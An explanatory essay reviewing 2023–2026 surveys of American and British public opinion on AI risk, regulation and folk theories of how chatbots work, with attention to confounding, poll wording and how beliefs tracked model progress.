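*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied support for rules using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, chosen to match the census on age, education, income and other characteristics. The survey measured perceived risk as average agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. Three other statements measured support for slowing AI development, and three more measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres big enough to train it, and on sentient machines.

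Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans. Bullock and colleagues then controlled for age, gender, race, income, education, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, companies and AI itself. People who scored one point higher on perceived risk still scored about half a point higher on support for a slowdown and 0.6 points higher on support for bans. These links are strong for a survey. Education had no detectable link with support for either policy.

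The link between worry about AI and support for rules may be strong partly because of the survey questions. Agreeing that AI may harm future generations and agreeing that governments should ban some of it both express disapproval, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. Pauketat and colleagues' experiments with Corion changed fear too little to show how much of the link is causal.

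People who trusted governments more with AI tended to support slowing it less (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to have more trust in companies and the technology, and people with that trust see less need for a slowdown. Among people with similar trust in companies and AI, those who trusted governments more supported a slowdown slightly more (0.09).

Bullock and colleagues did not ask people how they think models work. Their results describe how worry relates to support for rules, but do not show whether a folk theory of models underlies that worry.

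### How a link can vanish

In an invented survey of 1,000 people, 28% of those who see something like a mind in a chatbot are worried about AI, compared with 52% of those who don't. A newspaper might report that anthropomorphic theories make people complacent. The table breaks down the same people by how often they use chatbots.

| Invented group | People | Worried about AI | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
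| Frequent users who see a mind | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Frequent users who don't | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Rare users who see a mind | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Rare users who don't | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Everyone who sees a mind | 500 | 140 | 28% |
| Everyone who doesn't | 500 | 260 | 52% |

Whichever theory they hold, 20% of frequent users and 60% of rare users are worried. Believing that a model has a mind seems to reduce worry only because frequent users are more likely to hold that belief and less likely to worry.

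The newspaper could still be right. Seeing a mind in a chatbot may lead people to use it more, and using it may make them less worried. Comparing people who use chatbots equally often would then hide the effect, so the table would look the same whether or not the newspaper is right.

The same ambiguity appears in real data from Bullock and colleagues' survey. People with more exposure to AI were less in favour of slowing it (a standardized coefficient of −0.16), but the link disappeared after controlling for trust (0.04). Using AI and hearing about it may build trust, which then weakens support for a slowdown, or people who already trusted AI may have sought it out. Researchers would have to assign some people to use AI, or follow the same people over time to see whether use or trust changed first, to tell which explanation is right.

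A third factor can create a false link between a theory and a worry only if it is connected to both. Age might be such a factor, since older Poles were slightly more sceptical that ChatGPT is conscious and older Americans were more in favour of slowing or banning AI. If both patterns held in one country, people who deny that ChatGPT is conscious would appear more supportive of bans simply because they tend to be older. Politics could create the opposite link, since right-leaning Poles credited ChatGPT with slightly more consciousness and conservative Americans were more in favour of bans. Education probably matters less, because although more educated Poles were more sceptical about consciousness, education had no link with support for bans in the American survey.

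### Wanting rules without knowing the mechanism

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. In the Searchlight survey, 28% of adults thought that chatbots guess the next words, so even if everyone who thought this wanted more regulation, they would make up less than half of the 65%.

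People can reasonably want rules for a machine they don't understand. Hardly anyone who wants the government to inspect aircraft could explain how a jet engine works, and being unable to check an engine yourself is a good reason to want an inspector. It is harder to say what the demand for AI rules rests on, if not a theory of how the models work.

Pessimism about AI accounts for part of the support for more regulation. Of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% thought the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact (a group of only about 90 people, so the figure could easily be ten points off). Overall, 65% of respondents wanted more regulation, while 42% expected a negative impact. Even if everyone who expected a somewhat negative impact wanted more regulation, pessimists would make up only about 38 of those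 65 percentage points. At least two fifths of the people who want more regulation therefore don't expect AI to be bad for the country on the whole.

Many people in Britain also feel both hope and worry about chatbots. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Of these, 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. People who feel both could want rules in order to keep the benefits.

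Distrust of AI companies may also help explain support for rules. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, trust in companies averaged 3.4 out of 7, and people who trusted them less were more in favour of a slowdown, even after the researchers allowed for perceived risk. That link was much weaker than the one with perceived risk, and for bans it disappeared. Distrust may still matter more than this suggests, because a person who thinks that companies put profit before safety will expect more harm from what they build. But distrust doesn't explain why people turn to governments, which they trusted even less (3.1). Perhaps they do so because they think governments have the power to act, as most respondents leaned towards saying when asked.

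Worry about jobs is widespread, but it can't explain on its own why most people support more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, though people can also worry about other people's jobs. Democrats were the most worried and Republicans the least, and support for more regulation followed the same order, from 77% of Democrats to 53% of Republicans. This pattern could arise because fear for jobs makes people want regulation, or because party loyalties shape both answers.

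Before showing participants any scenarios, Li and colleagues asked for their opinions of generative AI's impact, and 13% of answers mentioned job losses, 12% the environment and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. Privacy was not among the most common concerns, though people often worry about it when asked about it, as Wang and colleagues' participants did with Gemini. These worries, like Bender and Hanna's objections about energy and work, don't require a theory of language models. In the Annenberg survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

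The policies that Li and colleagues' participants wanted from governments fit this explanation best. Participants asked for laws against using AI to steal and scam, for guardrails and cleaner energy, and for a universal basic income to make up for lost jobs. These demands concern what AI does to people and who should pay for it, so they would make equal sense to someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database and someone who thinks of it as a mind.

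Folk theories might still affect which rules people prefer. A person who holds the look-up theory may want chatbots to use approved sources. Someone who thinks AI has wishes of its own may care most about an off switch. Someone who thinks of it as autocomplete may want hospitals to test its answers before relying on them. All three could tell a pollster that the government has done too little.

The Annenberg survey breaks down support for regulation by party and expectations, but not by beliefs about how AI works. To find out whether those beliefs matter, researchers would have to ask the same people how they think a chatbot produces its answers and which rules they want. They would also need to ask about use, trust, age and politics. The Searchlight Institute's dataset covers both attitudes and beliefs, so it would be a good place to start.

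## How public beliefs moved as models improved, 2023 to 2026

Most surveys of what people think about chatbots cover a single year, but the models have been changing quickly. In early 2023 chatbots still got long sums wrong, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. To find out whether public beliefs kept up, researchers have to ask similar groups of people the same question at different times, and few have done this with questions about what a model is.

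### A year of metaphors

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, came closest to tracking how public beliefs changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like ___" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and to give a reason. They told participants that this was not a test of knowledge. One person compared AI to "a friend you never had, but maybe never wanted". The study has no data for four of the 16 months because of technical problems. The researchers discarded 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left about 11,800.

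To group the answers, the researchers used a language model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. Another program sorted most of the answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef combining ingredients.

The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Fifty-seven people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief. The search engine and the library (5%) together make up 14% of answers, below the 45% who chose look-up in the Searchlight survey. But someone who compares AI to an assistant may also think it looks up its answers in a database.

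Cheng and colleagues then scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate the probability of "he" or "she" in place of "AI", and the probability of "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and a metaphor counts as human-like if its score is above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they used long lists of words that psychologists associate with each quality or its opposite, and measured which list a metaphor's embedding was closer to, on a scale from −1 to 1.

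Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a 34% rise would take a share of 30% to about 40%. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer, a search engine or a mirror.

The program can score a single answer badly wrong. For example, it rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm. Such errors matter less in an average of 1,000 answers, as long as the program errs in the same way every month.

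The fall in competence scores is harder to interpret. Computers, synthesizers and search engines are three of the four metaphors that score highest on competence, and the three that declined most clearly. If somebody who would have said "computer" in 2023 said "friend" in 2024, the competence score would fall even if she had come to think AI more capable. So the study provides little evidence that people came to think AI was less capable. In Chen and colleagues' study, ratings of models' cognitive capacities also fell over nine months, but the samples differed in how much people used chatbots.

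Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of AI use and survey date together explain 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 10% of the variation in their willingness to use it. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors and the three scores raises these figures to 21% and 18%. These are relative increases of 75% and 80%, as Cheng and colleagues report, but about four fifths of the variation remains unexplained. Participants also gave their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, so they may have tried to keep their answers consistent with it.

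Cheng and colleagues' sample matched the country on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but everyone in it came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. In the Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, Prolific users had more experience with AI and saw less risk in it than a nationally representative sample did, even after the institute adjusted for demographic differences. This matters more for the level of trust the study reports than for its trends, which compare Prolific users with other Prolific users.

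### The same question, year after year

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run its AIMS surveys since 2021. It found significant increases between 2021 and 2023 in how much of a mind people saw in AI, how much moral concern they had for it, how threatening they found it and how strongly they supported banning technologies related to AI sentience. People also came to expect sentient AI sooner. During that period, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine suggested that an existing AI might be sentient, and ChatGPT came out. It isn't clear from the comparison which of these events, if either, caused the changes.

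Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked in the same words whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines the answers from *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center) with figures on awareness from *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and on use from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew slightly changed the wording of its awareness and use questions in 2026.

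| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Have heard a lot about AI | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 26% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 40% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 48% | 44% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. The latest survey has a margin of error of ±1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the difference between two surveys with that many respondents has a margin of about ±2.5 points. The small changes after 2023 could therefore all be due to chance. Yet over those three years, models improved greatly and the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than doubled.

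Although the total is flat, concern is still rising among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among people aged 30 and over, it rose mainly in the first two years. Only about a fifth of American adults are under 30, so a ten-point rise among them would add only two points to the total.

Pew's question is about a feeling, so people could change their theory of what a chatbot is without changing their answer. The meaning of "AI" may also have changed while the question stayed the same. In February 2026, Pew asked for the first time what technology comes to mind when people think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew has no 2021 answers for comparison, but nobody could have named ChatGPT then because it was released in November 2022.

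In February 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, which was not significantly different from the previous September. But Quinnipiac University found that the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. People's reports of how much AI affected their daily lives stayed much the same over those 11 months, so the change probably came more from what they heard about schools than from any effect AI had on them.

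### What pollsters asked in 2026

Several polls in 2026 asked whether AI is developing too fast, but their results may not form a reliable trend. In Pew's February survey, 63% said that it was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in a late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said much the same.

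However, 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. If we leave out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% of the rest said "too quickly", and that share seems to have fallen by 11 points during 2026. If we instead assume that the unsure respondents would have chosen "about the right pace" when pressed, the two polls nearly agree, which would mean that opinion about the pace of AI barely changed.

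Polls by the same company can also differ. In a YouGov poll on 9–11 May, 71% said that AI was moving too fast. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so, which means the total must have been lower. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear from about the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The lower total does not show that this news reassured people.

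The party figures are easy to misread in the same way. YouGov found a 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, while AP-NORC found a 22-point gap (76% and 54%). President Trump had spoken out against slowing AI down, which might have influenced Republicans. But AP-NORC asked about AI technology "in the U.S.", and Republicans are more inclined than Democrats to care about competing with China, so the wording alone may have widened the gap.

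*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government. About as many said the same of protecting workers. The control result doesn't show how many people expect AI to escape, because someone who thinks of AI as a tool can also want it kept under control, as most people do with cars. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, brought up the film *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

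A September poll bears more directly on the theory that AI has no goals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they would rather slow development than stop it. Evidently, most Americans either don't believe that AI has no goals or aren't fully reassured by that belief. They may not expect such harm, though, since people also worry about house fires without thinking their house will burn down.

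YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a July poll that asked directly about ability. In it, 33% of Americans said AI could think better than the average person, 29% said it was worse and 25% saw no difference. AI's lead was 4 points over the average person, but 13 over Democrats and 15 over Republicans. Those answers can't all be judgments of thinking ability unless independents think much better than members of either party. Much of the difference comes from what people think of the other party, and the 52% who said AI thinks better than Trump were probably not all assessing AI either.

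The answers about kinds of task are more useful.

| Questions that require | AI is better than people | AI is worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

The look-up theory predicts this order, since a machine that fetches stored answers could supply many facts but invent nothing. Other theories predict it too. For example, people may think that machines are good at facts because computers always have been.

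On 21 November, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI will be able to solve math problems "that the best human mathematicians can't." *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day before, so the question asked people to predict something that had already happened. People who answer yes may know about such proofs or may just expect progress. Those who answer no may never have heard of the proofs, but they may also know about them and think that human mathematicians would eventually have solved the same problems, since a problem nobody has solved isn't necessarily one that nobody can. To find out what people knew, YouGov would have had to ask whether AI has already solved a problem that no human had solved.

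### Four responses to a more capable machine

Suppose Ellen believed in 2025 that AI can't reason, and then heard that it had proved a famous conjecture. She might respond in one of four ways, and each would show up differently in survey results.

| Response | What Ellen might think | What repeated surveys would show |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | "I was wrong. It can reason." | More people credit AI with reasoning, and expect more of it in other areas too |
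| Retreat | "It solves problems but doesn't understand them." | Ratings of ability rise, while ratings of understanding stay the same |
| Splitting | "Chatbots can't reason, but these agents can." | Answers about agents change, while answers about chatbots don't |
| No change | "I've never seen it do anything like that." | Answers stay the same, and few people can name anything new that AI has done |

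To tell these apart, researchers would have to survey the same people twice, asking about ability, understanding and particular kinds of system, and check what they had heard. None of the polls above does that, but some provide limited evidence.

There are signs that people have revised their beliefs about AI. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 51% of Americans in the May poll said AI was moving faster than they had expected. These people had noticed that their forecasts were wrong, but their idea of what AI is may not have changed, because someone who thinks of AI as a search engine can also be surprised by how fast it improves. The AIMS surveys are better evidence, since they found that people saw more of a mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but they compare years before the most impressive results.

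Retreat is sometimes a way to avoid admitting a mistake. But if Ellen meant all along that AI lacks understanding, she has nothing to take back, because a proof can't settle that question. Whether she has retreated depends on what she would have said in 2025 if asked what AI would never do. YouGov's July figures look a little like a retreat in progress, with people crediting AI with facts but reserving creativity for humans. But one poll can't show a change over time, and Americans may have ranked the three abilities that way for decades.

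Splitting barely shows up in polls about "AI". Suppose 100 people all think chatbots are harmless and agents are dangerous, and a pollster asks whether they worry about AI. Eighty think of a chatbot and say no, and twenty think of an agent and say yes. A year later, after a lot of news about agents, forty think of an agent and say yes. Worry has doubled in the poll, although nobody has changed their mind about either kind of system. A similar shift could explain part of the movement in any of the series above, including Pew's.

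Many Americans have had little chance to see the new abilities for themselves. In February 2026, 51% did not use chatbots and only 6% had used Claude, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Those who do use chatbots mostly ask for things that a chatbot could already do passably in 2023. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), the most common use was looking up the answer to a question, which 60% had done, while 24% had used AI to draft or proofread. Newer and older models give much the same answer to a simple question, such as how long to boil an egg.

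A person can also hear the news and fit it into an old theory. If Ellen thinks that chatbots look things up, she may assume that the machine found the proof in some forgotten journal. She would be wrong, but she could still be well informed about what AI had achieved. An unchanged survey answer would therefore not show that she had missed the news.

### When a solved task stops counting

Once a machine can do a task, people often stop treating that task as a sign of intelligence. This is known as the *AI effect*. The usual example is chess, which was considered a test of intellect until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and now a phone can do the same. In a much older case, which Pagel mentions, machines have been better than us at sums for decades, but nobody thinks a pocket calculator is clever.

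Mathematicians have begun to wonder whether their own work is next. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the remark and asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. If the AI effect takes hold here, people who once said a machine could never prove a deep theorem will come to see theorem proving as an advanced form of calculation.

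The AI effect is sometimes reasonable. Chess programs work by examining enormous numbers of positions, and anyone who learns this has good reason to conclude that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than they had supposed. People who downgrade a task merely because a machine has done it, without knowing how, have no such reason. One test is whether they also think less of the humans who do the task. Someone who now says that proving theorems takes no real intelligence, but still considers mathematicians brilliant for doing it, is applying a double standard.

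The AI effect makes survey trends hard to interpret even when the wording never changes. If people stop counting a task as "complex reasoning" once AI can do it, the share who tell YouGov that AI is better at complex reasoning could stay at 33% while AI improves every year. A flat trend could therefore mean either that people missed the progress or that they noticed it and raised their standard. YouGov's mathematics question, despite its faults, has the advantage of naming a task. Pollsters could ask every year whether AI can do each task on a fixed list and how much intelligence each task takes. The AI effect would then show up as a fall in the intelligence people think a task takes, soon after a rise in the share who say AI can do it.

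### Capability and its rivals

Pew's figures for worry about AI rose in 2023 and then stopped rising, though models improved more in later years. This suggests that growing capability is not the main cause of worry. One explanation is that progress affects the public when everyone can see it. ChatGPT was free and took a minute to try, whereas hardly anyone has used the systems that produced the proofs of 2026, and few people could judge those proofs. This explanation rests on a single jump, and several other factors could account for changes in opinion.

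Daily use of AI in private life rose from 15% of Americans in April 2025 to 21% in November, according to NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report* (2026), and the share who had never used it fell from about half to 38%. In YouGov's July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely to think it better than humans at all three kinds of question, but the poll doesn't show whether use leads to that belief or the belief leads to use.

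Using chatbots doesn't seem to make people optimistic about AI. Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older Americans to use ChatGPT (57% compared with 28%), yet adults under 30 are the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. A retired person may be impressed that a chatbot can do a junior analyst's work, while a 22-year-old may be worried by it. More capable models could therefore be raising concern among young people by making them fear for their jobs, even while the national average stays flat.

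Product design explains what Cheng and colleagues found better than capability does. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, a warmer chatbot seemed much more human-like, while a more competent one did not. In the metaphors, warmth and human-likeness both rose, but competence didn't. We'd expect this pattern if chatbots had become friendlier, or if people had started using them for friendlier purposes. But nobody measured how warm the chatbots were in each month of the study, and the link between warmth and human-likeness in individual metaphors is weak (a correlation of 0.17).

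News coverage probably did more than people's own use of ChatGPT to raise concern in 2023. Only 18% of Americans had used ChatGPT by then, so users alone could have produced the 14-point jump only if nearly four in five of them had newly become more concerned than excited. But hearing about AI can't always have the same effect, because the share who had heard a lot about it rose by another 14 points between 2023 and 2025 while concern fell slightly.

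Some beliefs change with politics and have little to do with AI. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026. Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans, which Gottfried and colleagues describe as a shift. The change of president is a more likely cause of that shift than improvements in language models.

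The warnings of September 2026 are the hardest to assess. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged. An insider's warning might change minds in a way that a better model does not, because the insider explains what the developments mean. People who couldn't say what a proof implies for their safety can understand someone quitting a well-paid job out of fear.

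The polls came too late to show whether this attention changed what people believed. CBS News published its results on 18 September, AP-NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, and Pew had last asked its question in June. September had also brought the Navier–Stokes announcement, calls for a slowdown from the leaders of AI companies, Trump's opposition to one, and a midterm campaign in which data centres were an issue. Weekly polls asking the same question might have separated the effects of some of these events. If Pew asks its question again next June, the answers will reflect the combined effects of all of them and the news about the Riemann hypothesis.
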